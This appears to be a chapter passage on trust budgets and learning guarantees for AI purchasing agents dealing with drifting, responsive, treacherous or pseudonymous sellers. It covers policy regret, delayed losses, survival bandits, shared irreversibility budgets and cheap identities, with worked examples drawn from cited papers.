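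Laboratory experiments with people support starting small. In *Building Rational Cooperation* (2006), James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson had pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma twice, keeping the total stakes fixed but varying how they were split between the rounds. Pairs did best when most of the stakes were in the second round. In a later experiment that Andreoni and Samuelson ran with Michael Kuhn, players chose the split themselves and learned to start small.

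The speed of growth mattered too. In *One Step at a Time* (2020), Maoliang Ye, Jie Zheng and colleagues studied groups in which everybody had to contribute for anybody to benefit, much as in the Stag Hunt. The required contribution was high from the start for some groups, jumped from low to high for others, and rose gradually to the same high level for others. The groups with the gradual rise cooperated more successfully at the high level than those that started there or jumped to it.

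## When the counterpart changes or responds

A seller may react to the buyer's behavior, for example by filling small orders honestly to win a large one. The loss guarantees of the previous sections mostly hold against such a seller, but the learning guarantees mostly fail or hold in a form that no longer measures what the agent has missed.

### Four kinds of counterpart

What matters here is what a counterpart's behaviour depends on, not whether the counterpart means well.

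A fixed counterpart's deliveries all come from the same distribution. Conservative UCB, which checks each trial against a pessimistic estimate of the budget, gives the agent both guarantees in this case.

A drifting counterpart changes gradually for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions, like a workshop whose machines wear out. The agent can keep its loss guarantee, but UCB's learning guarantee fails because the algorithm averages old deliveries with new ones.

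An adversarial counterpart may change by any amount from one round to the next. If it ignores the agent's past choices, its deliveries can be treated as fixed before the first round. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) calls such a counterpart oblivious, and the turncoat in the opening section is an example. Both guarantees still hold, because algorithms for adversarial bandits keep regret to about $\sqrt{T}$, including against drifting counterparts. But this regret is measured only against the best fixed choice. If a seller's batches are worth 0.75 for 500 rounds and nothing for the next 500, the best fixed choice is the supplier, with a total of 500. An agent that switched at the right moment would have earned 625, and low regret doesn't guarantee any of the extra 125.

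A responsive counterpart's behavior depends on the agent's earlier choices. Standard examples are tit-for-tat and a seller who keeps the best parts for regular customers. The agent can still limit its losses as long as the counterpart cannot influence the baseline, but no algorithm has a learning guarantee that covers every responsive counterpart.

### The floor does not need a steady seller

Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB respects its floor when payoffs are independent draws, and their floor applies to averages. A slightly weaker floor holds for the payoffs the agent actually receives, whatever the counterpart does. The argument needs three assumptions:

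1. Every payoff lies between 0 and 1.
2. The supplier pays exactly $\mu_0$ every time, and the agent knows $\mu_0$.
3. The agent sees the true payoff of each trial before the next round.

Let $S_t$ be the total the agent has received after $t$ rounds. The algorithm credits each of its $N_i$ trials with seller $i$ at $\lambda_i(t)$, the lower end of that seller's confidence interval. This is the seller's average payoff so far minus an allowance for uncertainty, or 0 if that would be negative. Since payoffs are never negative, $\lambda_i(t)$ cannot exceed the average, so $N_i\lambda_i(t)$ cannot exceed what the seller has delivered in total. The supplier's credit equals its deliveries by assumption 2. Adding everything up,

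$$\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\lambda_{a_s}(t) \;\le\; S_{t-1}.$$

The agent makes a trial with candidate $J$ only if its estimated budget is at least 0, which now implies

$$S_{t-1} + \lambda_J(t) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\mu_0 t.$$

At worst the trial pays nothing and $S_t = S_{t-1}$. Since $\lambda_J(t)$ is at most 1, the agent ends the trial at most one perfect batch below the floor. In a round with the supplier, its total rises by $\mu_0$ and the floor by only $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$, so any shortfall shrinks. Therefore

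$$S_t \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\mu_0 t - 1 \qquad\text{for every } t.$$

These steps hold wherever the payoffs come from, so the seller may change over time, know the agent's program or respond to every order. The missing 1 arises because the algorithm's test includes $\lambda_J(t)$ from a batch that hasn't arrived yet. If the agent leaves that term out, the floor holds exactly. Wu and colleagues' rule for adversarial payoffs leaves it out because it counts only what has arrived.

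These assumptions matter. If payoffs can be negative, raising a negative lower end to 0 would credit the seller with more than it delivered. If the supplier's batches vary around $\mu_0$, a run of bad batches can leave the agent with less than it has credited. The agent also has to recompute its credits as new deliveries come in, because credits fixed at the time of the trial would keep rewarding a seller for what it used to deliver. If a method judges sellers partly by their features, a cheat who resembles honest sellers may also get credit for batches it never sent.

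### A betrayal after 200 good rounds

Suppose a seller's batches are worth 0.6 for 200 rounds and nothing afterwards. The supplier still delivers 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the agent counts what it actually receives. (The example leaves out the nine purchases from the supplier that the agent needs before its first trial.)

Each good round adds $0.60 - 0.45 = 0.15$ to the budget, so the surplus is 30 when the betrayal begins. Each bad round removes 0.45, so the floor permits 66 bad rounds. Over those rounds, the agent goes from 20 ahead of the supplier to 13 behind. It has still kept to the rule throughout, because its total of 120 after 266 rounds is just over 90% of the supplier's 133. A fixed trust budget of 10 does only slightly better. The agent would stop after 60 bad rounds, having lost its lead of 20 and the 10 that the budget allows.

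The learning rule doesn't help here, because the seller's average doesn't drop below 0.5 until after the fortieth bad round, and UCB uses the upper end of the interval, which is higher still. With one seller and a failure probability of 1%, the simplest intervals in Wu and colleagues' paper would keep plain UCB prepaying for about 370 bad rounds. Conservative UCB would pull back almost at once, but only because it had never given the seller full credit for its record. After 200 trials, its allowance for uncertainty is about 90, three times the surplus. It would have needed some 1,200 purchases from the supplier to build up enough budget for those trials.

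A simple remedy is to cap the budget at some amount $C$, so that good rounds add nothing once it is full. With $C = 4.5$, the agent stops after ten bad rounds and keeps most of what it had gained. The cap also strengthens the guarantee, because the agent now receives a total of at least 0.45 a round minus $C$ over any stretch of rounds, not just from the start. It also prevents the agent from prepaying for more than ten rounds' worth of parts in a single order.

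Alternatively, old surplus can expire. Suppose the agent must pass a further test that counts only the last 50 rounds. The surplus in that window is 7.5 when the betrayal begins. Each bad round subtracts 0.45 and pushes a good round worth 0.15 out of the window, so the agent stops after twelve bad rounds.

| Rule | Budget when the betrayal begins | Bad rounds permitted | Position relative to the supplier afterwards |
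|---|---|---|---|
| 90% floor only | 30 | 66 | 13 behind |
| Floor, with surplus capped at 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 15 ahead |
| Floor, with a second test on the last 50 rounds | 7.5 | 12 | 14 ahead |

Both remedies make the agent less patient with honest sellers. If a strike stops the factory of a seller who has delivered reliably for years, the seller loses the customer after ten or twelve missed batches, just as the fraud does. The agent can return to the seller, but under the 50-round test it must first buy from the supplier 45 times.

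### Regret that ignores how others respond

It is easier to guarantee a limit on losses than to guarantee learning, because losses depend only on what happened. Learning is measured by regret, which also depends on what would have happened under different choices, and that is hard to define when the counterpart responds to those choices.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, mutual cooperation pays 3/4, mutual defection pays 1/4, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. If the partner plays tit-for-tat and cooperates first, an agent that always cooperates earns 75 over 100 rounds. The regret defined in the opening section, which theorists call external regret, compares this with what the agent would have earned by always defecting if the partner's moves had stayed the same. Since the partner cooperated every time, that payoff is 100, and the agent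 appears to have missed 25. But if the agent had always defected, the partner would have stopped cooperating after the first round, and the agent would have earned $1 + 99 \times \tfrac14 = 25.75$.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe the benchmark in external regret as a peculiar situation in which the counterpart reacts to one sequence of choices while the agent secretly plays another. They propose policy regret instead, which lets the counterpart respond. If $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ is the agent's payoff in round $t$ after the choices $a_1$ to $a_t$, the two are

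$$\text{external: } \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t),$$

$$\text{policy: } \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a,\dots,a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

Against tit-for-tat they rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

| Agent | Earns in 100 rounds | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Always defects | 25.75 | 0 | 49.25 |

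The defector has no external regret because its own defections cause its partner to defect in every round after the first, and cooperating with a defector yields a payoff of zero. Arora, Dekel and Tewari call this a way to cheat, since an algorithm can lower its regret by making the options it didn't take look bad.

Ordinary learning algorithms fall into this trap. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that a player whose external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ must end up defecting almost all the time in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They also show that cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is nearly optimal, even compared with strategies that change from round to round. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, when the partner can no longer respond, and the gain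 is small and does not grow with the length of the game.

An agent can't always keep both external regret and policy regret low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) construct a counterexample in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. If the agent took the same action in the last two rounds, the counterpart pays 1/2 for repeating it and 1 for switching. If those two actions differed, it pays 0. Repeating one action forever earns the most, but in each round a switch would have paid twice as much, so the agent's external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. The agent can avoid this only by switching so often that it earns almost nothing.

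### Partners no algorithm can learn to work with

Policy regret is the right measure, but no algorithm can keep it low against every counterpart. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with a counterpart that responds only to the agent's first move. It picks an action that the agent takes first with probability $p > 0$. If the agent takes that action, every later round goes as badly as possible, and otherwise they all go as well as possible. The agent's expected policy regret over $T$ rounds is about $pT$, but its external regret is zero because nothing it does after the first round matters.

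The counterparts in Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, are more cooperative. In their first example, the agent and its partner each choose an action, and the agent's payoffs are:

| | Partner plays $b_1$ | Partner plays $b_2$ | Partner plays $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays $a_1$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays $a_2$ | 0 | 2 | 1 |

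One possible partner plays $b_1$ as long as the agent plays $a_1$, but switches to the safe action $b_3$ forever if the agent ever plays $a_2$. The other plays $b_2$ as long as the agent plays $a_2$, and switches to $b_3$ forever if the agent ever plays $a_1$. Game theorists call such strategies grim triggers. With either partner, an agent that knew the convention would earn 2 a round. An agent that doesn't know the convention has to guess in the first round, and a wrong guess leaves it with 1 a round forever. The best it can do is toss a coin, for an average of 3/2.

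Loftin and Oliehoek think a partner could reasonably retreat to a safe option permanently when someone behaves unexpectedly. They therefore consider only partners who forgive, which they call open-ended. With such a partner, an agent that commits to one action from now on must get the same long-run average payoff whatever it did before. Their main theorem shows that this forgiveness isn't enough.

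The proof uses a game with $N$ actions in which the agent earns 1 if it matches its partner and 0 otherwise. The partner knows the agent's algorithm. If the agent eventually settles on one action, the partner can play at random until the agent has almost certainly settled, and afterwards reward only the action the agent was least likely to choose. The agent settles on that action with probability at most $1/N$, and otherwise it averages about $1/N$. Its expected average is therefore at most slightly above $2/N$, when it could have had 1. If the agent never stops switching, the partner can predict how long it will stay with its current action and play at random for that long. The agent then switches shortly before the partner would have started to match it.

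An agent could also decide by chance whether to settle. Loftin and Oliehoek cover this case by combining the two bounds. For any algorithm, some forgiving partner leaves the agent short of what it could have earned by at least about

$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$$

a round in the long run. That is 1/18 with three actions, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of actions grows.

An agent with a fixed trust budget eventually stops experimenting, and it may stop one order before its partner would have started to reciprocate. A percentage floor continues to allow new trials, but they are usually short, and a partner may reciprocate only after a longer one.

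The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every partner, but an algorithm could still succeed with a typical one. A partner that makes an algorithm fail has to be designed against that particular algorithm. For algorithms that may or may not settle, such a partner's strategy may not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable forgiving partner.

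### Partners with short memories

Learning becomes possible if the counterpart forgets. Suppose its behaviour depends only on the agent's last $m$ choices, as tit-for-tat depends on the last one. Arora, Dekel and Tewari then convert any ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret. The agent holds each choice for a block of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$, and gives the algorithm the block's average payoff as if it were a single round. Only the first $m$ rounds of a block still reflect earlier choices. If the original algorithm's regret over $J$ rounds is $R(J)$, the policy regret is at most

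$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

For a standard algorithm with $R(J)$ of order $\sqrt{J}$, the best block length is of order $T^{1/3}$ and the policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 rounds and a memory of one round, the blocks last 22 rounds and the policy regret bound is about 950, while external regret against an oblivious seller would be about 100.

These blocks conflict with a trust budget. Each prepayment puts 0.5 at risk, so a block of 22 risks 11, and a fraud would exhaust a budget of 10 before the first block ended. The agent needs long commitments to learn how a responsive partner behaves, but it must also be able to leave early to limit its losses to a cheat.

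Loftin and Oliehoek discuss a looser condition, which they call flexibility. A partner is flexible if, whatever has happened so far, the agent's average payoff from following one strategy approaches that strategy's long-run value at a known rate. Existing algorithms can learn with flexible partners because this rate determines roughly how long they need to wait. But many learning agents aren't flexible. Fictitious play, for example, chooses the best reply to everything its partner has done so far. If the agent has played one action for 1,000 rounds and then changes, a partner using fictitious play in the game above takes about another 1,000 rounds to follow. A fair trial of a new strategy therefore has to be longer when the two have interacted for longer.

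How long an AI agent remembers past interactions depends on how its developers build it. An agent that starts every session afresh retains nothing from earlier ones, while one that keeps a file on each customer could penalize a customer indefinitely for past bad behavior.

Liu and colleagues show that a short memory can be misleading, too. Their counterpart looks back only one round, but it sees its own last move as well as the agent's. It reaches a verdict on the agent in the first two rounds and then copies its own last move forever, so the verdict never fades. (Arora, Dekel and Tewari avoid this problem because their counterpart's behaviour depends only on the agent's recent choices.) Liu and colleagues therefore ask for a memory that fades. If two histories end with the same $L$ rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most

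$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{L+1}},$$

where $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and nine identical rounds, the probabilities agree to within about 0.1%.

The condition excludes grim triggers and also strict tit-for-tat, whose probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1. Tit-for-tat with occasional random moves can satisfy it if $\gamma$ is close to 1. But the simplest of Liu and colleagues' algorithms requires $\gamma \le 1/8$ when there are two players. In a game with two actions, the partner could then barely respond, because its probability of cooperating could range at most from about 47% to 53%.

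### Partners who change slowly or react little

Another of Liu and colleagues' algorithms allows strong responses, as long as the counterpart's way of responding changes slowly. It also requires a limited memory and some randomness in every situation. If $\Delta_T$ is how much the counterpart's strategy and the benchmark change in total over $T$ rounds, the average regret falls below $\varepsilon$ once $T$ is of order $\Delta_T/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted regret takes sixteen times as many rounds for the same amount of change.

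Slow change is fairly plausible for deployed AI agents. If a developer updates a seller's model once a month, the seller's strategy may change abruptly at each update but can stay the same in between, so the total change remains small over thousands of orders. The information requirement is harder to meet. After each round, the algorithm uses the counterpart's full strategy, including how it would have responded to histories that didn't occur, but a purchasing agent sees only what the seller actually did.

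Hu and colleagues make a different assumption for the learning guarantee of COMPASS-Hedge, their algorithm for agents that see every option's payoff. The counterpart may remember everything, but its reactions must be small in total. In round $t$, the agent's history may change an option's expected payoff by at most $\varepsilon_t$, and these amounts may sum to at most a constant times $\sqrt{T}$. Hu and colleagues describe this behaviour as drifting rather than vindictive. External and policy regret then differ by at most that sum, so low external regret again implies low policy regret.

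Tit-for-tat far exceeds this limit, because the agent's last move changes its current payoff by up to 3/4 in every round. With a constant of 1, the limit over 10,000 rounds is 100, enough for about 133 responses of that size. The assumption fits a large seller for whom one buyer hardly matters.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that learning algorithms often react slowly. They call an algorithm stable if changing the last few moves it has seen barely alters its choices. Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, and multiplicative weights, the method behind Hedge, are both stable. When two stable algorithms play each other, low external regret implies low policy regret for both.

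These learners may still fail to cooperate. Policy regret here counts only responses to the agent's last few moves, and a stable learner barely responds to those. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two of these learners end up defecting and earn 1/4 each, with no regret of either kind.

Learners can also destroy cooperation that already exists. *The Price of Paranoia*, by Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, studies two agents that learn together in a Stag Hunt. Cooperating is the better choice only if the partner's probability of cooperating is above a threshold. The threshold is 1/2 if successful cooperation is worth 1, failed cooperation 0 and hunting alone 0.5 whatever the partner does. A partner that is still learning also tries other actions, which look just like betrayal. Even a partner that cooperates 60% of the time, which is above the threshold, will cooperate in fewer than five of ten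 rounds about 17% of the time. An agent that responds to such a run by cooperating less makes cooperation less worthwhile for its partner, and both can end up hunting alone.

Caution about variable payoffs makes this worse, because cooperation is the option whose payoff varies. Ganguly and colleagues instead make the agent learn more slowly when its partner is unpredictable. In their simulations, this preserved almost full cooperation under heavy noise, where ordinary learners stopped cooperating. It failed when partners changed extremely fast. For a trust budget, this means a cap tight enough to stop a partner that starts defecting within ten rounds may also end a partnership with one that is only experimenting.

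### Partners who want to cooperate

All these conditions describe how a counterpart reacts but not why. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that it adapts for a reason. For example, it might use a complicated strategy only if it expects a simpler one to earn less. Under this assumption, a counterpart that is sure the agent will play $a_1$ would not use a grim trigger, because always playing $b_1$ is simpler and earns as much. They propose this as a research direction and do not prove a learning guarantee.

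In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) assume that every member of a population has low external regret against anyone, and that any two members do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium of the single-round game. An outsider may still fail to cooperate with them, because the members may rely on a convention the outsider doesn't know.

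Suppose members of a population recognise each other by an opening sequence of five moves, with two options for each move. Two players then have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible joint openings. An outsider who has never watched the population fails to identify itself correctly about 97% of the time, and one who has seen half of the openings fails about 48% of the time. In Loftin and colleagues' example, members also permanently drop the convention once their regret with a partner exceeds a threshold, much as an agent with a trust budget returns to its baseline.

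An outsider can solve the problem by watching members deal with each other. The outsider imitates them through the opening and long enough to reach a good outcome. It then commits to a fixed strategy, chosen so that the partner's best reply is also good for the partner. A partner with low regret will find that reply. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the imitation phase, but not with the length of the whole relationship.

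This may be the most practical condition for AI agents, since marketplaces could keep logs of earlier deals. However, it has a serious gap, because a population of habitual defectors also meets it when mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The condition helps when partners need to coordinate, as in the Stag Hunt, but not when each is tempted to cheat.

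### A baseline nobody observes

The proof of the floor assumed that the supplier gives a payoff of 0.5 whatever happens between the agent and the stranger. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such supplier. The cautious move is to defect, and its payoff depends on the partner the agent is deciding whether to trust.

With the tit-for-tat partner, the cooperating agent earned 75 in 100 rounds. An "always defect" baseline would have earned 100 against the moves the partner actually made, or 25.75 if the partner had responded to the defections. A 90% floor is therefore 90 by the first figure and about 23 by the second. An agent that uses the partner's actual moves would conclude that it was 15 below the floor and would have to stop cooperating with an ideal partner, even though it had earned almost three times as much as the baseline would have.

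The error can also make the floor too low. A supplier that favours regular customers, as in the earlier example, may deliver only 0.3 to an agent that has been trying strangers. If the agent takes 0.3 as its baseline, its floor is 0.27 a round instead of 0.45. Over 1,000 rounds it could lose 180 more than the company meant to allow.

A company can't determine what the baseline would have earned by keeping better records of the same relationship, because those records cover only the history that took place. Even full information would show only what other choices would have earned at each point, given what had already happened. A company that deals with many similar counterparts could keep some of them on baseline terms and compare the results, but this works only if the counterparts don't learn how it treats the others.

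A baseline that the counterpart can't influence is simpler. The agent can use an outside option, such as a fixed-price contract with another supplier or not buying at all. Otherwise it can use its security level, which already allows for the counterpart's worst possible response. Over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma the security level is 25, and ARCTIC measures its risk capital from that level. The agent can calculate its security level from the rules of the game and can return to that level in expectation at any time, whatever has happened before.

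The security level is a low standard, though. In the opening section's Stag Hunt, it is 25 over 100 rounds, while an agent that defects against a partner who always cooperates earns 75. An agent that promised only to earn at least 25 could earn 50 less than this and still keep its promise.

The table assumes that the agent credits only payoffs it has received. Every row except the last also assumes that the counterpart cannot affect the baseline.

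| Counterpart | Loss guarantee | Learning guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Holds | Holds |
| Drifting | Holds | Fails for plain UCB; adversarial algorithms nearly match the best fixed choice |
| Adversarial but indifferent to the agent's past | Holds | Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ relative to the best fixed choice |
| Responsive, but only to the agent's last few choices | Holds | Policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ if the agent commits for long enough blocks |
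| Responsive, with small reactions in total | Holds | Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, if the agent sees every payoff |
| Responsive without limits | Holds | None; policy regret can grow in proportion to $T$ |
| Responsive and able to affect the baseline | Holds only relative to an outside option or the security level | None in general |

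## Losses that are hidden, delayed, irreversible or spread over many identities

An agent can stay at or above its floor when dealing with a treacherous seller because it budgets for the worst outcome before each trial and learns the actual result before the next. This works only if the worst outcome has a known limit, the result appears immediately, and the agent attributes the loss to the right counterpart.

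### Losses that show up late

Suppose a seller's batches appear to be worth 0.75 each, but the parts fail thirty rounds later and turn out to be worthless. An agent with a trust budget of 10 records each batch at its apparent value, so after thirty rounds its recorded balance against the supplier is +7.5. Once the parts start failing, the agent writes off one old batch and records a new one each round, and the balance falls by 0.5 per round. It reaches −10 after 65 rounds in total, when the true shortfall is 32.5. The other 22.5 comes from thirty batches that haven't failed yet, each overvalued by 0.75.

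The loss guarantee is easy to repair if the agent knows how long a defect can stay hidden. The agent values every batch at 0 until the thirty rounds have passed. Under this rule it has to stop after twenty purchases, which keeps its total loss within 10. The rule also slows down dealings with honest sellers, because the first good result arrives only in round 31.

A leaked password is harder to handle because the risk has no end date and the possible loss isn't limited by the price of a batch. Suppose the agent gives a seller a password to the company's stock system so that the seller can plan deliveries. The seller could do nothing for a month and then use the password to redirect a warehouse's worth of goods. The company can restore both limits with narrower permissions, such as a password that expires on delivery and gives access only to the stock levels for this order, but it can't recover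 information that the seller has already copied.

For payments, the usual remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until somebody has checked the delivery. If a batch never arrives, the purchasing agent gets its money back and loses only the time it takes to reorder. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a settlement standard for AI agents that uses escrow when the buyer risks only a fee, such as the price of a slide deck. If the buyer must hand over something valuable before anyone can check the result, such as money for an agent to trade with, the standard adds an underwriter, who charges a premium, may require the seller to post collateral, and reimburses the buyer for failures listed in the contract. Escrow would not have protected the buyer against the parts that fail after thirty rounds, because they would have passed inspection.

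Delays also make learning harder. Phased Aggression, the method that limits baseline regret to a constant, gives its learner more weight once some option is far enough ahead of the baseline. If many results are missing, that lead may not be real. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) calls the missing losses a "hidden debt" and requires a larger lead to allow for them.

The size of the extra margin depends on the total delay $D$, which adds up how many rounds late each result arrives. If $m$ results are missing at the same time, their delays must be at least $1, 2, \dots, m$, so $m(m+1)/2 \le D$. This limits $m$ to $(\sqrt{8D+1}-1)/2$. Each missing result can shift the estimated lead by up to $2/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability with which the baseline tries any option. The extra margin is therefore

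$$\xi = \frac{\sqrt{8D+1}-1}{\delta}.$$

The agent doesn't know the total delay $D$ in advance, so Prudent-Banker starts with a low guess. Whenever the total delay observed so far exceeds the guess, the algorithm sets a new guess at twice that total and returns most of the weight to the baseline. Its expected baseline regret grows as $1+\log D$, and its ordinary regret is of order $(\sqrt{T}+\sqrt{D})/\sqrt{\delta}$, up to logarithmic factors. Hu and colleagues prove that no algorithm with baseline regret this small can have substantially lower ordinary regret in the worst case.

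These guarantees are useful only over very long runs. If every result arrives thirty rounds late for 10,000 rounds, the total delay $D$ is 300,000. With $\delta = 0.01$, the extra margin alone is about 155,000. No seller can get more than 10,000 ahead in that time, so the agent stays close to its baseline throughout. In Hu and colleagues' 50,000-round simulations, Prudent-Banker moved to its learner and stayed there when results were immediate, but kept falling back to the baseline and starting again when they were delayed.

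The method also requires that each loss lie between 0 and 1, that every result eventually arrive with a record of the round that caused it, and that losses and delays not respond to what the agent does. The baseline must try every option, so the purchasing agent would regularly have to prepay sellers it doesn't know. A stolen password breaks most of these conditions. The damage can far exceed the value of one batch, the thief chooses when to use the password, and the company may never find out which seller leaked it.

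### Losses that end the game

In the settings covered so far, an agent that used up its trust budget could go back to the supplier. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study an agent without this fallback. It starts with capital $B$, each deal adds or removes at most 1, and the agent must stop for good when the capital runs out. Riou and colleagues note that conservative bandits assume a safe option that can rebuild the budget, but an investor or a team testing a new medicine may have no safe option.

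This agent has to consider each seller's ratio of losses to gains as well as the average payoff. Its risk of bankruptcy depends on that ratio, as it did for the trust budget emptied by bad luck in the opening section. If the agent stays with one seller, it eventually goes bankrupt with probability $(p_-/p_+)^B$, where $p_+$ is the probability of gaining 1 in a deal and $p_-$ is the smaller probability of losing 1.

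Suppose an agent dealing with seller A gains one unit in 10% of deals, loses one unit in 1%, and breaks even in the rest. With seller B, it gains one unit in 60% of deals and loses one in 40%. B has the higher average gain per deal, 0.20 units against 0.09. But an agent that starts with 5 units of capital has a 13% chance of going bankrupt with B, and a 1 in 100,000 chance with A. It should start with A and move to B when it has enough capital to survive a run of losses.

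Riou and colleagues prove that, whatever policy an agent follows, it has linear regret with some set of sellers if it doesn't know them in advance. Suppose an agent has a capital of 1 and can choose between two sellers. One brings a gain of 1 in 90% of deals, the other in 60%, and both bring a loss of 1 otherwise. An agent that knows which seller is better survives with probability 0.89. If it tries the worse seller once and then switches, it survives with probability 0.59. A bankrupt agent earns nothing in any remaining round, so the expected loss in earnings from this lower chance of survival grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

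They recommend dividing the capital among the sellers and dropping any seller who has used up their share. If payoffs are −1, 0 or 1, the probability of bankruptcy is the product of the probabilities that each seller uses up their own share. No policy can lower this probability for some sets of sellers without raising it for others. In a second version, the agent assigns new, larger shares once its capital has grown enough, so it can return to sellers it dropped too early. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (Veroutis and Godin, 2024) instead uses an objective that weighs the agent's aversion to ruin against expected reward.

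Dividing the capital protects the agent less when there are many bad sellers. Suppose the agent has capital of 10 and faces one good seller, who brings a gain of 1 in three deals out of four and a loss of 1 otherwise. With one fraudulent seller as well, each seller gets a share of 5, and the agent goes bankrupt with probability 1/243. With nine fraudulent sellers, each seller gets a share of 1, and the probability of bankruptcy rises to 1/3.

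These results assume that a single deal can't lose more than 1. If one deal can wipe out all the agent's capital, no learning rule can help, because the first mistake may leave the agent with nothing. The company needs a hard limit that the agent can't override, such as a payment card capped at the price of one batch, or permission to read a database but not delete from it. The limit has to apply to everything the seller can reach, because a spending cap doesn't protect the database.

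### One limit for many agents

A cap on each action doesn't limit the total. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents that worked for one company. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerated a total exposure of up to $250,000. A price alert then made all the agents try to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, with an average exposure of 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, exposure reached 48 times the limit.

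Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared account for losses that nobody can undo. Before an action takes effect, software outside the agents estimates how much the company could lose after any refunds and repairs. Only 5% of cases exceed this pessimistic estimate, which is 52% of an order's value in the simulation. If the amount would put the agent, its workflow or the company over its limit, the software blocks the action. Otherwise, it reserves the amount in all three accounts. This kept the company's exposure at about half its limit for every fleet size tested.

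The shared account also limits an attacker who splits a large transfer into small ones. Separate caps let the whole $1.5 million through, while the shared account let through $459,000 however finely the attacker split it. Stopping all the agents once losses reached the limit was less effective, because by then they had placed orders they couldn't reverse. If the company noticed losses fifty time steps late, its exposure reached 2.2 times the limit.

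The shared account approved only 14% of the orders in the rush, and ordinary orders afterwards had to wait until the budget was renewed. Its protection also depends on accurate estimates. When attackers passed off final transfers as refundable, the company exceeded its limit in 77% of runs. In another test, the average share the company could recover fell from 75% to 25% because of the rush itself. The software had estimated each order's risk separately, and the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs.

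### Cheap identities

A company that gives every stranger a separate trust budget has a similar problem. If each budget is $b$, an attacker with $m$ identities can take $mb$, and software identities can cost almost nothing. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, according to *Hacking Moltbook*, a review by the cloud security company Wiz. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. If a buyer had trusted each agent with one batch, at a risk of 0.5, the average owner, with about 88 agents, could have taken 44.

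*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses how free identities affect cooperation. In its model, players meet in random pairs for a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. Everyone can look up each name's history. If names are permanent, players can sustain almost full cooperation by defecting against anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape punishment.

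In theory, the players could prevent this by agreeing that everybody will defect forever after a single betrayal. But in a large population, somebody cheats or makes a mistake in almost every round, so cooperation would collapse.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer always cooperates with an established player. If players typically stay for many rounds, the established player cheats the newcomer about half the time. Being cheated lowers the newcomer's payoff by 2, so a newcomer loses about 1 on average by joining. That equals the extra payoff from cheating a partner, so players no longer gain by cheating and then taking a new name. Established players gain only half of what newcomers lose, so each arrival lowers the population's total payoff by about 1/2.

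An established name must be worth enough more than a new one to discourage cheating. Friedman and Resnick prove that the least wasteful way to create this difference is a transfer, or dues, from newcomers to established players. In a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one with such dues. Starting newcomers on small stakes is less efficient, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up. A purchasing agent could collect dues by paying a new seller less for its first few batches.

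Other measures change how much an attacker can take and what an honest newcomer has to put up with.

| Measure | Most that $m$ identities can take | Burden on an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of $b$ for each stranger | $mb$ | None |
| One budget of $B$ for all strangers | $B$ | Others may have used up the budget |
| Entry fee of $F$ | $mb$, after paying $mF$ | Pays $F$ before the first sale |
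| Verified identity, with a budget of $b$ each | $b$ for each real person involved | Must prove its identity and cannot start afresh |

A shared budget works even if the agent doesn't know who is behind a name, but frauds can use up money meant for trying honest sellers. Suppose fake sellers outnumber honest ones 99 to 1, and the agent picks strangers at random. A shared budget of 10 covers twenty total losses, so the agent has only an 18% chance of finding an honest seller before the money runs out. An attacker could exploit this to keep competitors out of the market.

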